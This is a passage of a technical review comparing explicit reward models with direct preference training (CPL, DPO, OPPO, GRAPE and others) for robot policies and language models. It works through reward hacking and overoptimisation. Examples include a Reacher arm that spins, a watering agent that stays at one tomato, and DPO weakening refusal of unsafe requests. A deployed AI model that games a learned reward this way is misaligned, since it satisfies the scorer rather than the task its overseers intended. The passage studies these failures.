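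Hejna and colleagues stress that this predictor takes entire segments as input, not single state–action pairs, so it is not a reward or advantage function. The distinction matters because the procedure never maximises the predictor over new actions. But part of the case for CPL is that it trains only on human choices, and in this test a learned model supplied most of the training targets. That model's mistakes therefore enter the policy's training data.

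### Searching for a preferred context

In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) give exploitation as a reason to drop the reward model. They warn that a separate policy optimiser may exploit loopholes in a miscalibrated reward function. They also argue that a single number per step discards information about the task. Their method, OPPO, represents a whole trajectory as a high-dimensional vector z.

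An encoder network maps a recorded trajectory to its vector z. A contextual policy, π(a|s, z), takes z and the current state and learns to reproduce the trajectory's actions. This training step needs no preference labels. The resulting policy can imitate good or bad behaviour, depending on z.

The comparisons then determine which vector to use. OPPO keeps a trainable vector z\* that stands for ideal behaviour. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the encodings of the preferred and rejected trajectories, the loss is

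max(‖z\* − z⁺‖ − ‖z\* − z⁻‖ + m, 0)

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two vectors and m is a fixed margin. With m = 1 and distances of 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5. If z\* moves so that the first distance falls to 1 and the second stays at 2.5, the loss is zero. After training, the robot acts according to π(a|s, z\*).

For their loss, Kang and colleagues assume that a person compares each trajectory with an imagined optimal one and chooses the one more similar to it. They describe this model of human choice as close to the regret model. The comparisons also train the encoder. When Kang and colleagues stopped using them for this, preferred and rejected trajectories were mixed in the vector space, and the total score on three datasets fell from 200.4 to 184.2.

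OPPO searches for a point, z\*, that does well under a learned measure, even though it has no reward to maximise. Nothing forces z\* to match the encoding of a real trajectory. Suppose the vectors lie on a line, with the rejected trajectory at 0 and the preferred one at 1. If z\* is 1, its distance to the preferred trajectory minus its distance to the rejected one is 0 − 1 = −1. If z\* is 50, the difference is 49 − 50, which is also −1. The comparison therefore does not distinguish the preferred trajectory from a point far beyond it. OPPO penalises long vectors from the encoder, but as Kang and colleagues describe the penalty, it does not apply to z\*. The contextual policy could therefore receive a vector unlike any it was trained on, which would make its behaviour hard to predict.

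This did not cause visible harm in their tests. On eight of nine datasets, the same contextual policy scored higher with z\* than with the encoding of the best trajectory in the data. The total scores were 717.7 with z\* and 581.9 with that encoding. The labels came from a script that had access to the true reward. Results were less reliable with fewer labels. On one hopper dataset, reducing the number of labels from 50,000 to 500 lowered the score from 88.9 to 68.5 and raised the standard deviation from 2.3 to 22.8.

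A newer design puts the comparisons into the policy's input. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train transformers on many tasks so that the policy can adapt to a new task from a few comparisons, without changing its parameters. They call the approach "reward-free" because the model never observes a numerical reward, but the term doesn't rule out estimation. For training without labels of optimal actions, they use estimators that take the comparisons from one task as input and share what they learn across tasks.

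### Robot policies without a cheap log-probability

CPL and DPO need the log-probability of a recorded action. Some vision-language-action models generate movements as a sequence of tokens, so the log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Others generate continuous movements by diffusion or a related technique called flow matching, and calculating the log-probability for these takes too much compute during training.

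A flow-matching policy starts from random noise ε and gradually transforms it into an action a, which is usually a chunk of several future movements. In training, the algorithm picks a time t between 0 and 1 and takes the point

aₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta

on the straight line from the noise to a recorded action. A network v then learns to predict the direction of that line. Its error is

ℓ(a) = ‖v(aₜ, t, s) − (a − ε)‖².

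The policy generates an action by following the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Computing that action's exact probability requires tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes the space of possible actions along the way. *CrossVLA* (2026) describes the determinants needed for this as too computationally demanding to be practical.

The usual substitute for log π(a|s) is the negative error, −ℓ(a), because a policy whose network accurately predicts the direction towards an action should be likely to produce that action. In DPO's loss, ℓ_ref(a) − ℓ(a) then replaces the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. *CrossVLA* averages the error over four evenly spaced times. *FlowPRO* (2026), a reward-free method for vision-language-action models, takes the same substitute from earlier work on video generation and diffusion policies.

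This surrogate is inexact. *DEFLECT* (2026) explains that the error ℓ relates to a lower bound on the log-probability, and that the gap between the bound and the true value depends on the network's parameters. DPO uses differences between scores, so a constant gap would cancel, but a gap that changes during training need not. The surrogate can then improve without a matching change in what the policy is likely to do. The surrogate in *CrossVLA* also treats a factor that varies with the action, the noise and the time as part of the constant β. Estimating ℓ from a few random draws adds random error.

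Suppose the reference policy has an error of 0.04 on both the preferred and the rejected action. After training, the errors are 0.01 and 0.25. The margin in DPO's loss has grown by

(0.04 − 0.01) − (0.04 − 0.25) = 0.24

and 0.21 of this comes from predicting the rejected action badly. The figure does not reveal what the policy now does in place of that action. Exact log-probabilities don't reveal this either, but they at least belong to a distribution that sums to 1. CPL's proofs use that property, and exp(−ℓ) does not have it. The surrogate therefore loses the theoretical guarantees along with the exact probability. *FlowPRO* includes the ordinary flow-matching loss on preferred actions, which should keep the policy accurate on them.

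*Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) obtains a usable probability in another way. It adds random noise to each step of the flow, so that every step follows a normal distribution with a simple formula. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of the whole path from noise to action. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) also trains on the probabilities of individual steps, and both papers use these probabilities for online reinforcement learning with a reward. The approach is harder to apply to recorded comparisons, because a demonstration contains the final action but not the path that led to it.

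### Comparisons from models and from interventions

Labelling robot videos takes a lot of human time, so some methods replace the human labeller as well as the reward model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents PLARE, which gets its labels from Gemini, Google's vision-language model. For each pair of clips, Gemini receives a description of the task and the first, middle and last frames of each clip. It describes and compares the two sequences, and a second query turns its answer into a label. The policy then trains on these labels with the CPL loss.

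Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on four tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. They used 10,000 comparisons per task, which Gemini took about ten hours to label. The closest baseline, RL-VLM-F, fitted a reward model to the same labels and trained the policy with IQL. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column shows CPL with correct labels instead of Gemini's.

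| Task | Correct labels from Gemini | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | CPL, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70.0 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | 69.4 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Plate Slide | 80.7 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Door Open | 70.0 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Average | 72.5 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 |

Both methods learned from the same faulty labels, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether a reward model is needed. PLARE did clearly better on Drawer Open and Plate Slide and about equally well on Sweep Into. Some of its advantage may come from tuning. Luu and colleagues chose the best dropout rate for each task (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting), and they say that RL-VLM-F's reward model would need additional tuning offline. But tuning does not explain the whole gap, because PLARE still averages 68.7% with a dropout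 rate of 0.25 on every task.

The results also show that direct training does not protect against wrong labels. Correct labels would have raised success by 18.5 points on Sweep Into and 14 points on Door Open. About 30% of the labels on Drawer Open were also wrong, but they lowered success by only about 2 points, so the share of wrong labels alone does not predict how much success drops. Luu and colleagues report the best average over a moving window of checkpoints, so the scores would not reveal a decline late in training.

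They also trained a physical seven-jointed Sawyer arm to pick up a banana and to open a drawer. The data were 100 episodes in which a person steered the arm by keyboard, and about 60% of these succeeded. Gemini labelled 1,000 comparisons. PLARE had the highest success rates and RL-VLM-F also learned both tasks, while a reward based on the similarity between image and task description failed completely. Each method had only ten trials, so small differences between them mean little.

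Comparisons don't always require a labeller. *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* treats successful demonstrations as preferred to recorded failures and to synthetic behaviour from outside the dataset. The synthetic examples directly discourage unrecorded actions, which can include good ones.

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies preference training to OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model first trained by imitation. It extends DPO from single actions to whole trajectories by adding up the log-probability ratios of all their steps. The two trajectories in a pair start from the same state and run to the end of the attempt, which meets two of the three conditions under which DPO's algebra carries over to sequences. The third, deterministic transitions, holds only approximately on a real robot.

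The pairs come from an automatic score. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, another vision model finds key points in the scene, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. The score for a trajectory is a weighted sum of three parts:

- an external reward, which is the product of exp(−cost) over the stages;
- the log-probability that the current policy gives to the trajectory;
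- a success indicator, which is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise.

If the stage costs are 0.5 and 1, for example, the external reward is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. GRAPE ranks each task's trajectories by total score, pairs the top ones with the bottom ones, and trains on the pairs.

Each round of GRAPE starts with new trajectories from the latest policy. This brings back the loop that CPL breaks, but with an automatic score in place of a reward model. If a cost function only measures the distance between gripper and object, a policy could do well on that part of the score by hovering next to the object. The success indicator limits this exploitation because it depends on the real outcome. The log-probability term doesn't help, since it is higher for whatever the policy already tends to do.

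In 300 trials with a physical robot across 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for DPO on individual steps and 32.3% for imitation alone. On tasks like those in training, the rates were 67.5%, 50% and 45%. These results support learning from failures and comparing whole trajectories. They cannot show whether direct training resists exploitation, because no baseline used reinforcement learning to maximise the same score. Zhang and colleagues consider reinforcement learning impractical for models of this size because it needs too many trials.

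Action preferences can come from people who are already supervising the robot. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (2025), a person intervenes to correct the robot when it fails, and the method uses these interventions to mark actions as desirable or undesirable. It does not need matched pairs of attempts, which are hard to collect because physical interactions are often irreversible. As the policy changes, people see its new mistakes and can correct them. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the same kind of continued feedback prevented persistent exploitation.

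The table below lists what each method learns and what it uses while training the policy. GRAPE comes last because it repeatedly scores new behaviour from the policy during training.

| Method | What it learns | What the policy optimiser queries | Where an error could be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | Reward, Q-function, value function, policy | Q and V at recorded actions, computed from predicted rewards | Recorded actions whose predicted reward or value is too high |
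| CPL, Hejna and colleagues | Policy | Labels for the compared clips | Actions outside the data, whose probability can rise unchecked |
| CPL with 100 or 500 human labels | Preference predictor, policy | The predictor's labels for recorded clips | Recorded clips that the predictor wrongly prefers |
| IPL, Hejna and Sadigh | Q-function, value function, policy | Q and V at recorded actions | Recorded actions with inflated Q-values |
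| DPPO, An and colleagues | Preference predictor, policy | The predictor's labels, and distances to recorded actions | Recorded clips that the predictor wrongly prefers |
| OPPO, Kang and colleagues | Trajectory encoder, contextual policy, preferred vector z\* | Distances between z\* and encoded trajectories | A z\* far from the encoding of any real trajectory |
| PLARE, Luu and colleagues | Policy; the labelling model is already trained | Gemini's labels for recorded clips | Clips that look successful in three frames |
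| DPO for flow policies, as in *CrossVLA* | Network that predicts flow directions | Prediction errors on the compared actions | A surrogate score that improves while the true probabilities do not |
| GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues | Policy; other models write the cost functions | Rankings of the policy's own new trajectories | New behaviour that satisfies the cost functions but not the task |

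## The case that exploitation moves into the policy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), co-written by six of CPL's seven authors, provides some of the strongest evidence that direct training does not cure exploitation. Language models trained by DPO and two similar methods got worse with too much optimisation, much as models that maximise a learned reward do. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a direct method still learns a reward, in the form of the policy's own probabilities. The comparisons constrain this reward so loosely that many policies fit them equally well, including policies that mostly take actions nobody compared.

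Rafailov and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism is the same. A direct method trained on a fixed dataset never scores the policy's new behaviour, so its decline needs another explanation.

### The policy and its scorer are one object

DPO gives every action an implicit reward,

r(s, a) = β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)].

The implicit reward is positive if training has made the action more likely than under the reference policy, and negative if less likely. As in DPO's derivation, only differences between the rewards of actions in the same state are meaningful. In CPL without a reference policy, the corresponding score is the implicit advantage, α log π(a|s).

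In the two-stage pipeline, the reward model can be wrong about an action without affecting the policy. P-IQL's policy imitates recorded actions, so if its reward model overrated a violent torque that is absent from the data, the arm might never apply it. Under DPO, an action's score and its probability determine each other, so with β = 0.1, overrating an action by 1 multiplies its odds against the other actions in that state by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Reinforcement learning would reach the same policy if it fully maximised the same reward under the same KL penalty, but a two-stage pipeline can stop optimising earlier or keep to recorded actions.

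### Changes that leave the loss the same

Hejna and colleagues set out the central argument in the original CPL paper. List every state–action pair in the task, and write the policy as one long vector of log-probabilities, log π. Each comparison becomes a vector x of the same length. It has γᵗ at the pair that the preferred clip contains at step t, −γᵗ at the corresponding pair in the rejected clip, and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of x with α log π is the difference between the two clips' scores, so the loss over all comparisons is

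−Σ log logistic(α xᵢ · log π).

The policy affects the loss only through these dot products. If a change to log π is orthogonal to every comparison vector, the predictions and the loss stay the same. Such changes make up the null space of the matrix whose rows are the comparison vectors.

In the single-state example from CPL, the policy gave the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the rejected action 0.2. Suppose the remaining 0.2 belongs to one action that appears in no comparison, so the comparison vector is (1, −1, 0). Halving the first two probabilities to 0.3 and 0.1 lowers both logarithms by 0.69, and the two changes cancel in the dot product of the comparison vector and the log probabilities. The predicted preference is still 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 and the loss is still 0.288, but the unseen action has gone from 0.2 to 0.6 and is now the most likely.

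The table shows this case and some others. The implicit rewards assume β = 1 and a reference policy of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Implicit reward of the unseen action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Both compared actions halved | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.288 |
| Unseen action reduced | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −1.61 | 0.288 |
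| Preferred action almost abandoned | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 1.60 | 0.010 |

The null space allows good changes as well as bad ones. Reducing the unseen action's probability to 0.04 also leaves the loss at 0.288, and the resulting policy takes the preferred action more often than the original policy does.

In a real task the null space is very large. Even a small task with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 state–action pairs. With 500 comparisons, the matrix has 500 rows, so at least 9,500 independent directions of change leave the loss the same. Requiring probabilities to sum to 1 removes one direction per state, which leaves at least 8,500. Longer clips don't reduce this number, because a comparison of two 64-step clips is still one row. With no discounting, a policy could become more likely to copy one step of a preferred clip and less likely to copy another, and the loss would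 stay the same if the two changes in log-probability cancelled.

Hejna and colleagues extend the construction to any task with discrete actions, if the null space includes changes to recorded actions and every affected state has at least one unrecorded action. They shift probability from recorded actions to an unrecorded action, in a direction that the comparisons do not constrain. They conclude that infinitely many policies share the same minimum, and that the most likely behaviour under some of these policies is outside the data.

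### Why contradictory labels matter

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the argument with one state, three actions and two labels that rank the first two actions in opposite orders. If the reference policy gives these two actions equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) are therefore both optimal, although the second almost always takes the action that nobody compared. The policy (0, 0, 1), which always takes that action, is optimal only as a limit, because the loss would contain the logarithm of zero.

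The null space would exist even without the contradiction, because a single comparison leaves the sum of the two probabilities free. The contradiction gives the loss a minimum at a finite ratio between the probabilities. If every label favours the first action, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, from 0.288 at 3 to 1 to 0.010 at 99 to 1 and 0.001 at 999 to 1. No finite ratio is best, and the implicit reward of the rejected action falls without limit. If the first action wins c₁ comparisons and the second wins c₂, the loss is lowest when α times the logarithm of the ratio equals log(c₁/c₂). With three wins to one and α = 1, the best ratio is 3 to 1, so the three policies in the table with this ratio are all exactly optimal for those labels.

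Robot datasets often contain no contradictory preference labels. In CPL's sparse datasets, each clip appears in only one comparison, and in its dense datasets, the labels amount to a ranking of all the clips. A flexible enough policy could therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) works out what this means for DPO, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to responses outside the data. The policy in the last row of the table is of this kind. It takes the preferred action only 1% of the time, yet its loss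 is far below that of the original example because it takes the rejected action a hundred times less often than the preferred one. β can slow the approach to such a policy, but Fisch and colleagues show that it does not change where training ends up.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) removes only part of the problem. Its loss is (x − 1)², where x is the difference between the two implicit rewards. This loss is lowest when x is 1, so minimizing it does not keep increasing the difference. However, the loss depends only on that difference, so the probabilities of both compared actions can still fall together.

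### One preference in a tree of choices

To see where training moves probability, Rafailov and colleagues built a decision process small enough to track every possible path, a tree with three actions at each state and three steps, which makes 27 paths. The policy was a recurrent neural network that first imitated three demonstrated paths and then trained on a single preference between two of them. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), which stops penalising a pair once the difference between its implicit rewards exceeds a fixed margin. They ran each method with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

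All three methods moved a substantial share of probability to paths outside the data, usually to just a few of them. The probability of the two compared paths could fall considerably during training. Results were similar at all three values of β. DPO's results were noisy, and one of its runs seemed to keep a good deal of probability on the preferred path. Rafailov and colleagues repeated that experiment three times and saw similar noise, which they attribute to the many solutions the loss allows.

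The experiment deliberately uses an extreme case, a single comparison, whereas real datasets hold far more. The tree also has no true reward, so the results show that probability moved away from the recorded paths, but not that behaviour got worse. Some of the unrecorded paths differ from a recorded one only in the last action, which doesn't affect where the path ends.

### Overoptimisation curves for direct methods

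Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 evidence about quality comes from language models. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β, where a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset, across 256 held-out posts.

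For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. Runs that allowed a large divergence peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then declined before the pass ended. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or no decline with IPO. DPO and SLiC showed the same pattern on another model, Gemma2-2b, trained on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

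The curve that Gao and colleagues found for explicit reward models also fitted these results, with the win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well, and both curves can rise and then fall, so the match is little evidence of a shared mechanism.

A direct method also gives few warning signs of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little or no relation to either the training loss or the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. This is expected under the null-space argument, because accuracy depends on the same differences as the loss and gives no information about responses outside the comparisons. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*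 (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that accuracy on pairs does not by itself establish that a model generates better responses.

A falling probability for preferred responses is also an unreliable warning. The reference policy has usually been trained on those responses already, so their average implicit reward is roughly −β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference, measured on the reference policy's responses. This average starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away from the reference, whether it gets better or worse. In the experiments, quality improved at first as the average fell, and declined only later.

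Rafailov and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on the values that a DPO policy implies for unfinished responses. Each value is a soft maximum over all possible next tokens, including tokens that no comparison covers. Suppose one token has a value of 1 and an unseen token has an inflated value of 3, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted average is 1.2, while the soft maximum is 1.49 at β = 1 and 2.77 at β = 0.1. At a low β, a rare and overrated token can therefore largely determine the value of any unfinished response that leads to it, much as the maximum does in offline Q-learning. This would help explain why runs with a low β decline, but it is an interpretation. The DPO loss doesn't use these values as training targets, so errors need not spread as they do in Q-learning.

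### Whether training reaches the bad policies

The null-space argument proves that bad policies can have a low loss, but not that gradient descent finds them. A neural network cannot set each probability independently, and training usually starts from a policy that imitates the data. The outcome depends on how changing one probability changes the others.

Training a policy directly on preferences can push it past the preferred action. Suppose a robot policy draws a torque from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a trainable mean μ, and people prefer a torque of 1 to a torque of 2. With α = 1, the difference between the two log-probabilities is 1.5 − μ. If μ is 1, the policy centres on the preferred torque and the loss is 0.474. If μ is −3, the policy almost never applies a torque near 1, yet the loss is only 0.011. Every gradient step lowers μ, so training continues past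 the preferred torque. This policy moves away from the torques in the data even though it has only one parameter and no null space. Adding a second comparison, in which a torque of 1 beats a torque of 0, puts the minimum loss at exactly μ = 1.

Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO with a text model that ignores word order and has one parameter per word. For example, suppose the vocabulary has four words and "move slowly now" is preferred over "move quickly now". Training raises the parameter for "slowly", lowers the one for "quickly" by the same amount and doesn't change those for "move" and "now", which appear in both phrases. If all the parameters start at zero and those for "slowly" and "quickly" reach 3 and −3, "move" and "now" become less likely as "slowly" becomes more likely. The probability of the preferred phrase falls from 1.6% to 0.2%, while that of "slowly slowly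 slowly" rises to 75%.

Real language models can behave this way too. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained. According to their analysis, the answers that gain most are those whose internal representation lies in the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If "Never" were at −2 on a line, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1, the step from "Never" to "No" would point towards "Yes". This shift in probability can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place.

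In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were mostly being trained to prefer one refusal over another. The same training made the preferred responses more likely when it used more distinct pairs labelled by human raters. In general, the more similar the two responses were in the model's internal representation, the more the probability of the preferred one fell, and for the least similar pairs it rose.

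Training therefore reaches bad policies under some conditions, such as when the compared responses are similar. Interference between pairs may be another such condition. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and barely affected unrelated responses. With many pairs, updates for one pair also changed related responses in others, and the paper suggests this may be one reason preferred responses lose probability.

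Later work shows more clearly where the probability goes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that it can move to responses that nobody preferred but that were already likely before DPO. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a 410-million-parameter Pythia model became less likely to give either the preferred or the rejected response, and probability concentrated on outputs it was already confident in. This is mildly reassuring if robot policies behave the same way, because a policy that began by imitating recordings should be most confident in the recorded actions.

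Good performance can require moving probability outside the data. *C2-DPO* (2025) agrees that DPO-style losses leave the problem underspecified, but reports that the best performance usually comes from making some unseen answers more likely. In control, a policy that kept strictly to mediocre recordings could not do much better than them. But the loss cannot distinguish a useful unseen action from a harmful one.

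Harmful actions may do more damage in control than in these text experiments. Hejna and colleagues warn that a policy that extrapolates too far will reach states outside the data, where it has even less guidance. A policy that gives unrecorded actions a 5% probability at each step has only about a 4% chance of avoiding them for 64 steps. Robot comparisons may also resemble the pairs that caused the problem in Razin and colleagues' experiments. In CPL's main experiments, the compared clips for each task came from a policy that succeeded about half the time, so many pairs probably differed only slightly. That is a reason to expect the problem in robots, but the experiments that measured it used text.

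### Which faults remain

Of the three faults that get mistaken for exploitation, wrong labels and spurious features remain under direct training, because both come from the comparisons. Length was one such spurious feature in the summarisation experiments, where Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted it best in the smallest model, and in models of every size when the KL divergence had to stay small. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Penalising length changed the overoptimisation curve but did not remove the decline. Length plays the same role here as the signed difference did in the feeding task, but without a separate reward model.

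With a reward model, the remaining fault is that the policy reaches inputs where the model is wrong. Without one, an unseen action can instead gain probability because it shares parameters with preferred actions, or because the compared actions lost probability and the total must stay at one. In both cases, the policy can end up often taking actions that nobody evaluated.

"Exploitation" is a poor name for this, because a rising implicit reward doesn't show that the policy has found a flaw. Under DPO, the average implicit reward of the policy's own actions equals β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, so it rises as the policy moves further from the reference, whether the behaviour gets better or worse. In the table, with β = 1, it is 0.10 for the original example and 0.43 after the probabilities of both compared actions are halved, although the loss is the same. Rafailov and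 colleagues write that reward hacking "is not well-defined" for these methods. "Overoptimisation" is more accurate, because it refers only to the decline in true return. "Exploitation" still fits methods such as GRAPE, which repeatedly score the policy's new behaviour with something outside the policy.

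## The case for keeping an explicit reward model

The argument for an explicit reward model is that engineers can test it, compare it with others and correct it separately from the policy. An implicit reward doesn't allow this. If a DPO policy gives a violent torque too high a score, an engineer can lower that score only by lowering the torque's probability. That probability then has to go to other actions, which raises their scores. A reward network's outputs don't have to sum to a fixed total, so engineers can lower one score without having to raise others.

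### Testing, restricting and averaging the model

Reward models are usually tested on their accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is a weak test. The reward model behind Tien and colleagues' spinning Reacher arm passed it easily, yet rated the spinning policy far above the competent one. A better test is to score a good recording and a suspicious one. Scoring one clip of each policy would probably have exposed the fault. However, engineers often don't know what an exploit looks like until a policy has found it. A directly trained policy can also score clips, using its log-probabilities, but if the scores are wrong, the only remedy is to retrain the policy.

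Inspecting a learned reward can also reveal why a policy fails. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trained an agent to water tomatoes on a small grid, where the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward function rewarded the agent every time it entered a tomato square, and the agent stayed at a single tomato. In the comparisons, visiting more tomato squares had always been better. This diagnosis was possible because the grid is tiny, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their larger simulations are harder to interpret.

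A reward model can also have fewer inputs than the policy, which makes it possible to remove inputs that lead it to learn spurious features. Tien and colleagues' reward model for the Reacher task worked better without joint angles and speeds, but a policy needs them to choose torques. They therefore can't be removed when the same network is both policy and scorer.

Engineers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, and treat differences between their scores as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose five models score a gentle torque at 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and a violent torque that is absent from the data at −1, 1, 4, 7 and 9. The violent torque has the higher average, 4 compared with 3. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves about 0.3 for the violent torque and 2.9 for the gentle one, so training no longer steers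 the policy towards the violent torque. Lowering the scores of uncertain behaviour is called pessimism, and direct methods have versions of it too.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, five models could all learn the signed difference between spoon and mouth, and all assign a high reward to a spoon behind the head. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work on ensembles and other estimates of reward uncertainty, but warn that these may be brittle. The title of one cited paper, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The separate model can also learn an advantage instead of a reward, as in PAWS, a control method.

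### When one network is too limited

A separate reward model can also lead to a better policy when the policy network is too limited to represent the best one. Suppose a robot can grip objects slowly or fast. A quarter of the objects are glass, for which a slow grip is worth 10 more than a fast one. The rest are plastic, for which a fast grip is worth 1 more. The people who compare clips can see the material, and the reward model takes it as an input, but the policy doesn't, so it must use the same probability of a slow grip for every object.

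With unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns both differences exactly. A slow grip is then worth (10 − 3 × 1)/4 = 1.75 more on average. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each grip half the time, the best policy available grips slowly 85% of the time.

DPO fits the policy to the choices instead. People prefer the slow grip in almost 100% of the comparisons with glass and 27% of those with plastic, which is 45% overall. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy grips slowly 45% of the time. Each comparison counts as one choice, however much is at stake, so the large loss from broken glass gets too little weight. The expected reward minus the KL penalty, measured from the value of always gripping fast, is 1.22 for the two-stage policy and 0.79 for DPO. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy wouldn't help, because each would still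 be between the same two grips on the same mix of objects.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measures a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. If the reward network can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy, the two-stage route finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO never does better and sometimes does worse. Online DPO, which collects comparisons from the policy as it trains, doesn't always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble the true one.

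If the policy can see the material and the reward model can't, DPO has the advantage instead. The reward model learns only that people choose the slow grip 45% of the time, and the policy trained on it grips slowly 45% of the time for both glass and plastic. DPO learns to grip slowly almost always for glass and 27% of the time for plastic, which is optimal under the penalty. Removing inputs from a reward model is therefore risky, since it helps only if the true reward doesn't depend on them.

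The table summarises the results of Shi and colleagues for ordinary DPO.

| | Reward network can represent the true reward | Reward network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Both routes find it | DPO finds it; the two-stage route may do worse |
| **Policy network cannot** | The two-stage route finds the best policy available; DPO may do worse | Either may do better |

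In the bottom-right case, training with an explicit reward model and training directly on preferences give equally good policies if the explicit and implicit rewards can express exactly the same preferences. Online DPO can then do better than both because it collects comparisons of the current policy's behavior.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases on a GPT-2 language model with 774 million parameters. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage route did better with the weak policy and a perfect reward, while online DPO did better with the weak reward model and the full policy. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to the particularly weak reward model.

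### How many comparisons each route needs

With limited data, the comparison depends on how complicated the reward and the policy are. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse a simplified case with finitely many states and actions, and people who choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. The true reward is a weighted sum of d_R features. The policy is log-linear, meaning that each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features. With n comparisons, the shortfall from the best possible reward is of the order of

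√(d_R/n) for the two-stage route and d_P/(βn) for DPO

plus a term for the cost of staying close to the reference policy. These are minimax bounds, so they describe the worst case and no better guarantee is possible in general. The DPO bound also requires n to be large enough.

Suppose both dimensions are 100 and β = 1. Ignoring constants, the two expressions are equal at 100 comparisons. The two-stage route has the smaller shortfall below that number, and DPO does above it. If the reward needs only 10 features, the crossing point rises to 1,000 comparisons. If instead β falls to 0.1, it rises to 10,000.

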